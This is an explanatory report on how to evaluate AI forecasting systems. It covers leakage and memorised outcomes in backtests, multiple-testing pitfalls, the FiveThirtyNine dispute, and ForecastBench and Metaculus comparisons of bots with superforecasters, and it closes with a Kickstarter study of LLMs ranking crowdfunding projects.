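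Nobody can score such a scenario as they would a forecast, because it usually has no probability attached and its details make it very unlikely to come true exactly. If a scenario contains five independent developments, each with a 70% chance, the chance that all five happen is about 17%. A scenario can also be useful without coming true.

The battery maker can still score forecasts on questions taken from the stories, such as next December's lithium price. The scores would show how well the system predicts lithium prices, but not whether the four stories left out the development that mattered most.

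## Why do tests on past data overstate accuracy?

A prospective test of a five-year forecast takes five years, so researchers mostly use backtests, which test a program on past data. The battery maker could run one by having its program pick battery chemistries as if it were 2020, then comparing those picks with what has happened since. The backtest would probably overstate the program's accuracy, because information from after 2020 can leak into the program in several ways, and the cases that are easy to collect today may differ from those a forecaster faced in 2020.

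### Leakage before language models

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The true number is probably higher, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

Some of the errors are simple. One medical study predicted which patients had high blood pressure, and its features included whether they took drugs for it. Other errors, such as those in research on civil wars, could not have been found just by reading the papers. Political scientists had come to believe that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Among the papers Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed, all four that found complex models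 better than logistic regression had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two others wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth included variables that stood in for the outcome. After correction, the complex models were not meaningfully better than logistic regression.

### Models that already know the outcome

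An LLM may have read about the outcome in training, so a test on past data can overstate its accuracy even when the researcher handles the data perfectly. In July 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make drug ingredients, and at one point the next day its shares were up about 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B only Kodak's name, ticker symbol and the date, and asked it to answer whether the shares had gone "up" or "down", or "unknown". The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

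If this model makes a correct forecast from the Kodak headline, the answer could come from reasoning about the loan or from memory. Gao and colleagues therefore measured recall for each company and date as the total probability of "up" and "down". Average recall was well above zero for the years covered by the training data and fell to almost zero in the following year.

They then tested whether the model's forecasts from news headlines were more accurate where recall was stronger. During the training years, a one-step rise in the model's rating of a headline predicted a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened that effect by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third. After the training cutoff, recall made no significant difference. When the model used earnings calls to forecast companies' investment, the same increase in recall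 strengthened the effect by only about 12%.

The bias can be much larger for programs that trade. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that the Sharpe ratio of LLM trading agents (the return above that of a safe investment, divided by its variability) falls by 51% to 62% when the test uses data from after the model's knowledge cutoff. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) tested a way to suppress memorised outcomes on five fairly small models trading the shares of five very large companies. The method cut the average backtested return of the most affected model by 67%. It barely changed the three larger models' returns on data from 2025, which suggests that it mostly removed memory rather than skill.

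Telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome fails, according to a study that Metaculus (2026) cites. Hiding company names removes some clues but leaves others. Developers can also train a model only on text written before a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) takes this approach, but its models are small and the paper does not present them as replacements for the leading models.

Researchers often test a model only on events after its stated knowledge cutoff, but the stated date may be wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, the model replied that it knew of no such meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date might have been a guess, since newspapers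 were discussing a possible visit in October. A model's release date is a safer boundary, but it leaves less time for events to happen before a newer model replaces the one under test.

### Search results and records from the future

Search tools can leak outcomes too, because publishers often update a web page without changing its date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation, and limited the results to pages dated January to September 2024. One result was dated January but mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

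Search rankings can reveal what happened later, even if nobody has edited the pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Similarly, if the battery maker searched for sodium-battery news from 2020, the search engine might put the companies that later succeeded at the top.

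A filter can discard pages that obviously mention later events, but it may also remove pages that originally pointed to the wrong answer, making the forecaster's task easier. Searching a dated archive with simple word matching or an old embedding model is more reliable, although the results may be much less relevant. Metaculus reports that leakage affected 1.65% of the search results in Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, but one page that states the answer is enough to invalidate a question.

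Revised data cause a similar problem. Paleka and colleagues point out that the energy company Enron restated several years of earnings after its accounting scandal, and that many databases no longer hold the original figures. A model that "predicts" Enron's collapse from the corrected earnings uses information that investors lacked at the time. Similarly, when patent offices create a new class, they often move older patents into it, so a patent from 2010 may now carry a code that did not exist then.

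The time a headline was published can matter as much as the date. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested a rule that bought a company's shares for a day after a headline reporting good results and bet against them after bad results. The rule's backtested return depended on how the test treated 178 headlines published after the market closed, which a real trader could not have acted on until the next morning.

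Sometimes researchers can only limit leakage. *DIALECTIC* (2026), which evaluates start-ups, used a single January 2022 copy of the company database Crunchbase. Its developers acknowledge that some leakage may remain but consider the risk small, because the fields involved rarely change and contain nothing about later funding. They also warn that the baseline LLM's training data may have included the companies' outcomes, which would make their own system look worse by comparison.

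### Missing failures

A database of today's companies leaves out those that closed. Suppose the battery maker wants to know whether start-ups that expand aggressively are more likely to succeed. In an invented group of 100 start-ups from 2016, the outcomes are:

| | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Started in 2016 | 50 | 50 |
| Closed by 2026 | 30 | 5 |
| Succeeded | 10 | 15 |
| Success rate among survivors | 50% | 33% |
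| Success rate among all start-ups | 20% | 30% |

Aggressive expansion is the worse strategy across the full group of companies, but it looks like the better one among survivors because most of the companies that tried it have disappeared from the data. Technologies can also disappear from a sample, as when Farmer and Lafond removed those whose costs had not clearly fallen.

Questions written from the news have this problem too. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists write less about it afterwards, so a program that turns articles into questions is unlikely to ask about the company's revenue that autumn. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked that question, and the correct answer would have been zero.

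### Questions that give away their answers

Suppose the battery maker runs a backtest in 2026 that includes the question "Will any regulator approve a sodium-ion car battery before 2036?" Nobody can confirm that the answer is "no" until 2036. If the question already has an answer, it must be "yes", so a model can answer correctly without any information about batteries if its input reveals that the question is part of a backtest.

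Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had settled before their deadlines, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another dataset, the figure was at least 10%. To avoid this problem, researchers should use only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the test date.

Questions generated from news articles are often even easier, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask this unless it had happened. To measure how much such clues help, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on the dataset's earlier questions and gave it no news. It answered up to 80% of the later four-choice questions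 correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, where guessing scores 50%, it scored only 55% and 59%.

These findings show that a forecaster could score well without much skill, but Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that correcting the flaws would lower other researchers' published results.

### Choosing the best of many methods

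If the battery maker tries 20 worthless methods and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A report that describes only a method that passed would make it look effective.

Public leaderboards need the same correction for the number of tests. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, with the market prices they had received. At the usual 5% threshold, luck alone could produce about 26 apparent winners. After the correction, none of the forecasters beat the market price.

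An LLM agent makes this problem worse because it can generate and test hundreds of trading strategies without anyone counting them. The system in *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) records every attempt automatically, then reduces the reported result to account for the number of attempts.

A leaderboard can also reward gambling. Suppose 100 questions all depend on whether lithium becomes expensive, which has a 50% chance. Each event has a two-in-three chance of happening if lithium becomes expensive and a one-in-three chance if it doesn't. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who assumes that lithium will become expensive answers 67% to every question, and can expect a score of 0.22 if right and 0.33 if wrong. The gambler's average is worse, at 0.28, but a leaderboard covering one year would probably have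 a successful gambler at the top. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods.

### The FiveThirtyNine dispute

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. It used GPT-4o to search for news, weigh arguments for and against an event, and estimate its probability. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) backtested the bot on 177 Metaculus questions and reported an accuracy of 87.7% (±1.4 points), compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. They argued that crowds are mostly superhuman, so a bot that matches one is too. They said they were not claiming that the bot was superhuman in every respect, and that it did poorly on very recent events.

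Critics quickly found possible leaks. One example question in the announcement was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A commenter in the online discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming* searched Google for the topic with a cutoff of October 2023. The first result was an article dated August 2022 that included updates from April 2024. The commenter later found that the bot's code checked for labels showing when a page was last updated, but suspected the labels were unreliable. One of the bot's authors replied that he had screened for leaks more carefully than the critics assumed.

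The model's cutoff was also in doubt. The team had relied on GPT-4o having no information from after October 2023, but Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) reports that the model seemed to have information about an earthquake that November.

Danny Halawi, who had led earlier research on LLM forecasting, then ran the bot's code on 324 questions that had all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141. The bot trailed the crowd by about as much as it beat a constant guess of 50%. One commenter wanted someone else to check the rerun before trusting it. Even if the rerun is correct, it cannot show how much of the original result came from leakage, because the new questions were also harder (the crowd had scored 0.095 on the original ones).

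FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* objected that the bot beat the crowd only after recalibration, which the team had not applied to the crowd's forecasts. According to Metaculus, the bot scored 0.0999 before recalibration and 0.0934 after it, while the crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, declared a conflict of interest. It withdrew one of its criticisms because it had misread how the team calculated the crowd's score.

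The team had made the bot free to use, so anyone could check its forecasts for contradictions without waiting for events. Astral Codex Ten asked it about Próspera, a small private city in Honduras. The bot gave a 35% chance that the city's population would reach 1,000 in 2027, and the same chance that it would reach 100,000 in 2028. Metaculus invited the team to enter the bot in its live tournament and offered to pay the running costs. In 2026, Metaculus still listed the team's result among those that nobody had reliably reproduced in a large live test.

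### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can also disappoint because important technologies are much rarer in practice than in its test. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 candidate technologies matter, and that a detector catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies that matter | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Other technologies | 99 | 891 | 990 |
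| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 alarms, about 7%, are right. If half of the technologies in the backtest had mattered, the same detector would have raised 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones, making 89% of its alarms right.

Because successes are rare, researchers often include a higher share of them in a test than occurs in reality. In *VCBench* (2025), a test of how well LLMs predict which start-up founders will succeed, 9% of the founders are successes, compared with 1.9% in reality. The share of correct alarms from the detector above would fall from 44% at the 9% rate to 13% at the 1.9% rate. *VCBench* urges caution in applying its results to real investing.

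Reducing false alarms usually improves precision more than catching the last few important technologies. If the detector flagged only 1% of the unimportant technologies, about 45% of its alarms would be right. If it instead caught all ten important technologies but still flagged 10% of the rest, only 9% of its alarms would be right.

### What a sound test needs

The best protection against leakage is a prospective test, like the one Csaszar and colleagues ran on crowdfunding projects. Besides recording its predictions in advance, the battery maker should fix the model version, instructions and scoring rule, so that nobody can choose them later to suit the results. Metaculus ran a test of this kind in early 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions about events that had not yet happened.

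The test should include simple baselines, such as the base rate, the last known value or a market price. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) separated trading agents' returns into the parts explained by the overall market, general investment styles and the choice of particular shares. Share selection contributed close to nothing for one model and reduced returns for the others, so a passive portfolio with the same exposure to the market and those styles could have done at least as well.

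A test also needs enough outcomes to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one. FutureSearch criticised a 2024 study that used 31 questions and treated two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored about 0.19, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so the two would count as equivalent. Suppose the difference between two forecasters' squared errors varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 31 questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.036, too large to reliably detect a real advantage of 0.02. With 400 questions, it falls to 0.01. This assumes that the outcomes are independent, and 400 questions about lithium prices in the same month would provide far less evidence.

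Finally, the battery maker has to decide how much each kind of error costs. VCBench's score gives precision twice the weight of recall, which may suit an investor who can back only a few companies. The battery maker may prefer to give recall more weight. Compared with having no detector, the one in the table finds eight important technologies but leads to 99 wasted investigations. Even though 93% of its alarms are false, it is worth using if missing an important technology costs more than about 12 times as much as a wasted investigation.

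A backtest is still a quick way to reject bad methods. If a method can't beat the base rate even when leakage might be helping it, a live test is probably unnecessary. Backtests can also help developers compare versions of the same system, although one version may benefit more from leakage than another. There is little practical alternative to backtesting for 20-year forecasts of technology costs, and a formula that uses only past costs can't draw on memorised outcomes.

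Metaculus found that several systems that did well in backtests with strict cutoffs also did well in live tests. But bots whose makers never ran backtests were competitive too, and it is still unclear how well a lead in a backtest predicts a lead on future events. The battery maker could use backtests to narrow its options to two or three methods, then have each make monthly forecasts for a year before relying on any of them.

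## Do AI forecasters match the best human forecasters?

The best evidence comes from live contests, where leakage is much less of a problem because nobody knows the outcomes yet. In 2026, the leading AI systems came so close to the best human forecasters that these contests could no longer reliably separate them. But nearly all the scored questions were precisely worded and had answers within months.

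### How ForecastBench compares people and programs

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. A program writes half of them from templates and regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives the example of whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

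The superforecasters' scores come from a single round in July 2024, when 39 of them answered questions. ForecastBench uses their median forecast. Today's AI systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts everyone's scores for difficulty. On market questions, it takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts that of the market price on the day forecasts were due, so a negative score means that the forecaster beat the market. For example, if a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and the market price was 70%, the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.09, and the adjusted score is −0.05.

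The template questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well various forecasters did on them. If the superforecasters beat an older AI model by 0.05 in 2024, and a new system beats the same model by 0.05 on this year's questions, the method would rate the new system and the superforecasters as equal. That would be wrong if the older model had become easier to beat because its knowledge was out of date. ForecastBench therefore drops models from this calculation a year after their training cutoff. Comparing current systems with the 2024 superforecasters then requires a chain of models, and each link can add error.

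Since March 2026, ForecastBench has reported its results as an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Perfect forecasts score 100, and answering 50% to every question scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that a forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% probability to the actual outcome of every question.

### From a clear gap to likely parity

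In October 2025, the superforecasters were clearly ahead of GPT-4.5, the best AI model on the ForecastBench leaderboard. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year and would catch up around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5's score overstated its forecasting ability, because ForecastBench had given it the market prices and it mostly repeated them. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions and was typically within half a percentage point of the price.

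In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was the first to rank above them on market questions. The superforecasters still had a tiny lead overall in the autumn.

| | Better | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted Brier score, October 2025 | Lower | 0.081 | 0.101 |
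| Market questions, score relative to the market price, August 2026 (95% interval) | Lower | −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016) | −0.0220 (−0.0403 to −0.0055) |
| Market questions, index, August 2026 | Higher | 75.6 | 76.6 |
| All questions, index, autumn 2026 | Higher | 68.9 | 68.8 |

For comparison, Harford reports that ordinary people averaged 62.8 on the overall index and that LLMs with no special tuning scored just over 61.

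The institute based its claim of parity on p-values. A p-value here is the chance that luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute said that many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, which was more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It acknowledged that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

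Only index scores from the same date are comparable. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to ForecastBench's formula, which adds a forecaster's adjusted score to the market's average squared error on all market questions. That error rose from 0.0561 to 0.0769 as more questions were settled, so the superforecasters' Brier score in August was 0.0769 − 0.0173 = 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6.

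### Is the human baseline fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputed the finding eight days later in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the superforecasters had stopped taking part in the benchmark two years earlier. In 2024 they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas the company's forecasters normally discuss a question and revise their answers as news arrives. Earlier randomised trials had found that teams forecast better than individuals. The company also argued that ForecastBench's questions are unlike those its clients ask. For example, one market question was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a program can approach with sports statistics.

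Some superforecasters had raised similar doubts in a survey that the institute published in February 2026. Their median forecast was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, but many thought this would mean little. One argued that with so many AI systems taking part, one would eventually pass the human score by chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* criticises the institute's blog post about the survey for leaving these doubts out.

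The objection about teamwork is serious, because taking the median of 39 forecasts reduces individual errors but cannot replace discussion. The age of the baseline also matters, because human skill may have changed since 2024. Top forecasters now use AI for research, so a new human baseline might be better partly because of AI.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, and its evidence is limited. It reports that LLMs have not matched superforecasters in its client work, but acknowledges that the sample is small. It also cites a *Financial Times* backtest of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market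 gave it a little over 90%. They were right, but this is weak evidence of greater skill, because a forecast of 92% would have had a squared error of only 0.0064. If rates had not been cut, the 100% forecast would have had a squared error of 1.

### How much do forecasters add to the market price?

A forecaster can do well on market questions by repeating an accurate market price. None of the 527 entries that Dominus tested beat the market price after a correction for the number of tests. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their p-values, 0.004 and 0.017 respectively, would pass the usual 5% threshold without the correction. Dominus thinks it is fair to skip the correction for these two because the institute and Good Judgment had singled them out before the analysis.

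The test was harder than beating the price that forecasters were shown, which is how Dominus describes it. That price was ten days old when forecasts were due, whereas the test used the price on the due date, which had a lower average Brier score (0.0767 compared with 0.0843). The institute told Dominus that this was the right standard because competing systems have tools. Copying the older price would have earned about 70.9 on the index for market questions. About a quarter of the entries on the leaderboard scored higher, including Cassi's and the superforecasters', though some may have been lucky.

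Many AI forecasts are very close to the market price. For one anonymous system among the top 30, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of it. The system may have copied the price, but a good independent forecast could also agree with the market. The superforecasters had the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". Half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for improvement.

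The battery maker's questions probably have no market price to start from. ForecastBench ran its own basic models on the same market questions with and without prices. Their median index fell from 68.1 with prices to 51.5 without them, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. A system that does its own research should lose much less accuracy. Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, for example, was only moderately less accurate without prices. The battery maker should still ask a supplier how its system performs on questions that no market covers.

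### Bots against professionals on the same questions

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline in FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same new questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 contest, in which ten professionals, chosen for their records on the platform, had three days to answer each of 99 questions. They could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which meets part of Good Judgment's objection. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts. One typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of the year.

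Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, so luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. For such a question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability of the actual outcome / professionals' probability of it)

If the bots gave a 60% probability to what happened and the professionals gave 70%, the score is 100 × ln(0.60/0.70), or −15.4. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table shows each average score as a single forecast.

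| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability if professionals gave 70% to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69.1% |
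| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) | 69.8% |

The professionals' lead over AI forecasters in the second quarter of 2025 was far too large to be due to chance (Metaculus reports p = 0.00001). Less than a year later, most of that lead had gone. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the further change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to be statistically significant.

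The best individual professionals still beat the best bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Metaculus puts less weight on these rankings than on the team scores, because luck is more likely to distort a ranking of many individuals.

Combining forecasts may help explain why the bots do better as a team. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The professionals had already seen one another's forecasts, so they may have had less to gain from combining them. Adding weaker bots makes a team worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. If the battery maker combines several systems, it should choose a few good ones.

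In spring, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns that the samples were too small for much confidence in these differences.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

The p-value for the summer 2026 result was 0.935, which means that if the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that the teams are equally good. A test with very few questions could produce a high p-value even if one team were much better.

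The confidence interval for summer 2026 runs from about −6.5 to 6, so either team could have a modest real advantage. For example, if the professionals gave 70% to the actual outcome, the bots' typical forecast could be equivalent to anything from about 66% to 74%.

To show that two forecasters are equal for practical purposes, the battery maker would have to decide how large a difference it could ignore, then check whether the whole interval falls within that limit. If the limit were 5 points, about the difference between forecasts of 70% and 66.6%, the spring interval of −4.87 to 2.37 would just pass. The summer interval would fail because the result was less certain, even though the average gap was smaller. If the company could ignore only 2 points, neither tournament would be enough. Halving the width of the spring interval would take about 400 questions instead of 99.

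The ForecastBench data did not rule out equal accuracy (p = 0.14), but a real advantage for the superforecasters could easily produce such a p-value too.

### The Metaculus Cups

The Metaculus Cup is the platform's most popular contest for human forecasters. Bots can enter but cannot win prizes. In summer 2025, Mantic's bot came eighth out of 549 entrants and became the first bot to reach the top ten, according to a press report quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). In spring 2026, humans finished first and second, and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen finished third.

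The bots did better still for much of the summer 2026 Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives the standings on 20 August, while the contest was still running. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, followed by two humans with 621 and 588. Cassi's bot was fourth with 557, and Mantic's was fifth with 533. Bots held five of the top ten places.

These rankings are less reliable than FutureEval's comparison of teams. The Cup has only about 50 or 60 questions, so luck affects the rankings a lot, and most of the entrants are amateurs. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, calls such results "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

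Bots also benefit from answering nearly every question. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots, a fairly simple one based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, finished 33rd in a field of 1,130 humans, which put it in the top 3%. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that it also ranked 33rd against only the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group. Everyone who beat the bot had therefore answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

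### From the next quarter to the next five years

Most of the questions behind these results had precise wording and a short deadline, so the scores so far mostly reflect events that were settled quickly. FutureEval's spring questions were all settled between January and May 2026. ForecastBench includes some long-range questions, but it usually cannot score them until the deadline. For example, the 2030 question about landing on Mars will not count for years if nobody lands there.

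The battery maker's main question is whether sodium-ion cells will hold at least a tenth of the car-battery market by the end of 2030. A system forecasting Tesla's deliveries for one quarter can start with the previous quarter's figure and look for news that might change it. Sodium's share in 2030 depends on factories that don't exist yet and on subsidies that governments may change. There are also few earlier battery chemistries to compare it with. Alexander accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions, but says researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of questions.

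Good Judgment expects humans to keep an advantage when data are sparse and conditions are changing. That is plausible, but these contests have not tested it on forecasts five years ahead. Companies will be using different systems by the time anyone can score today's forecasts about 2030.

In the meantime, the battery maker can use AI for shorter-term questions that bear on the longer-term one, such as whether a given car maker will start selling a sodium-ion model by next June. For these questions, AI's speed may matter more than a small difference in accuracy. A co-director of a forecasting initiative at RAND, quoted by Guild of Scientific Troubadours, said that human forecasters would need months just to make a first forecast on all the questions such an organisation follows. A bot could update the battery maker's list every week, but the managers would still have to judge how much they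 can infer about 2030 from next June's answer.

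## Can AI pick winning ventures and strategies better than managers and investors?

The contests in the previous section scored probabilities, but managers often have to choose which few ventures or projects to fund from a longer list. In the most careful test of this task so far, leading LLMs ranked crowdfunding projects more accurately than managers or trained investors did. Studies of start-ups and acquisitions mostly rely on past data. In a simulated battery company, several of the newest models did worse than business students.

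### The Kickstarter tournament

On Kickstarter, people pledge money to projects that usually promise them the finished product in return. In autumn 2025, Csaszar and colleagues selected 30 American technology projects from the site that were each seeking at least $10,000. All had launched after the training cutoffs of the 19 LLMs they tested. GPT-5 condensed each project's page into about 500 words, leaving out its name, the money raised so far and any comments from backers. The forecasters worked only from these summaries.

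Each model compared every project with every other and predicted which would raise more. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, in case it favoured whichever project came first. That made 870 comparisons, and a project's number of wins set its place in the model's ranking.

Online, 346 employed managers each made three of the same comparisons, so their ranking combines the judgments of many people. The researchers had dropped 22 others who seemed to have used AI or had failed attention checks. The three investors were current or recent MBA students who had worked in fields such as banking, consulting and venture capital, so they were not a sample of the best professional investors. They sorted paper copies of the summaries on camera, without a computer.

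Everyone finished between 31 October and 2 November, and the researchers put the predictions in a public archive before they had the outcomes.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five funds captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' crowd | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
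| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

With 30 projects, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be due to chance, so the managers' overall ranking may have been no better than guessing. The paper gives the best investor's pair accuracy as roughly 60% in its introduction but 67% in its results section. The 67% figure fits a correlation of 0.45 much better.

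Scores also varied widely between models. Four of the five GPT-5 versions scored between 0.67 and 0.71, while the two Claude models ranked near the bottom of the LLMs. The average across all 19 models was 0.51.

### Two big winners and a simple rule

The last column of the table shows how much money a forecaster's five favourites raised, as a share of what the actual top five raised. Two projects explain how the managers reached 85% despite their poor correlation. A finger-worn controller for keyboard users and a modular vacuum cleaner together raised $910,610 of the top five's $1,167,888, or 78%. A forecaster who picked both was therefore sure of at least 78%, while missing either one capped the share at about 66%.

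Five random picks would include both projects only about 2% of the time, so the managers probably recognised something in them. For an investor whose returns depend on a few large successes, this column matters more than the correlation, but it is much less reliable because it depends heavily on two projects.

Of the 30 projects Csaszar and colleagues used, 13 were physical products and the rest were apps, websites or other software. The eight that raised the most were all physical. A forecaster who ranked every physical product above every digital one, with ties within each group, would have had a rank correlation of about 0.63, higher than any of the human results and the average model. Csaszar and colleagues did not compare the models with a simple rule like this.

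Such a rule is easy to find once the outcomes are known, so the researchers' second test, in which the models alone ranked 26 later projects, is a fairer check. The same rule would have scored about 0.58 there, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best models therefore seem to be better predictors than the rule, though perhaps not by much. The humans may have done worse partly because they were unfamiliar with what sells on Kickstarter. An investor used to backing software companies, for example, could have started with the wrong preference.

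### How large is the models' lead?

The gap between Gemini and the managers' crowd was very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). The gap between Gemini and the best investor was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.063). Luck also probably raised Gemini's result more than the investor's, because Gemini was the best of 19 models and the investor was the best of only three investors.

The second test shows how much luck can affect a model's score. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.71 in the first test and 0.49 in the second. The models' rankings in the two tests had a correlation of 0.54, so a company could expect a leading model to do fairly well again, but not necessarily to stay in first place. No humans took part in the second test, so the comparison with people is based only on the original 30 projects.

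The investors also had a harder format, because they ranked all 30 projects at once. The researchers call this method error-prone when explaining why they had the models compare pairs instead. The managers did compare pairs, but each read only six summaries and so had little chance to learn what a typical project looked like.

Another weakness is that GPT-5 both wrote the summaries and was one of the contestants. Its summaries may have stressed the details that most influence its own judgements. Gemini came first without having written them, but text summaries might still suit LLMs in general better than people, who would normally look at the product and watch the founders' video.

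### Why averaging with a human did not help

Combining forecasts often improves them, so Csaszar and colleagues averaged Gemini's ranking with the best investor's. The combined ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the money raised, lower than the 0.74 for Gemini's ranking alone.

The arithmetic shows when such an average would help. Suppose two forecasters' rankings have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the outcome, and r₁₂ with each other. The correlation of their equal-weight average with the outcome is approximately

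(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2r₁₂)

Gemini's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with actual outcomes, and the investor's had 0.45. Given those figures, a simple average of the two rankings beats Gemini alone only if their correlation with each other is below about 0.29. The average's reported correlation of 0.67 with outcomes implies that the two rankings correlated at about 0.58. At that level, even the best possible weights, chosen with hindsight, would have left the combination at 0.74, so the investor's ranking contained almost no useful information that Gemini's lacked. If the two rankings had correlated at only 0.2, their simple average would have reached about 0.77.

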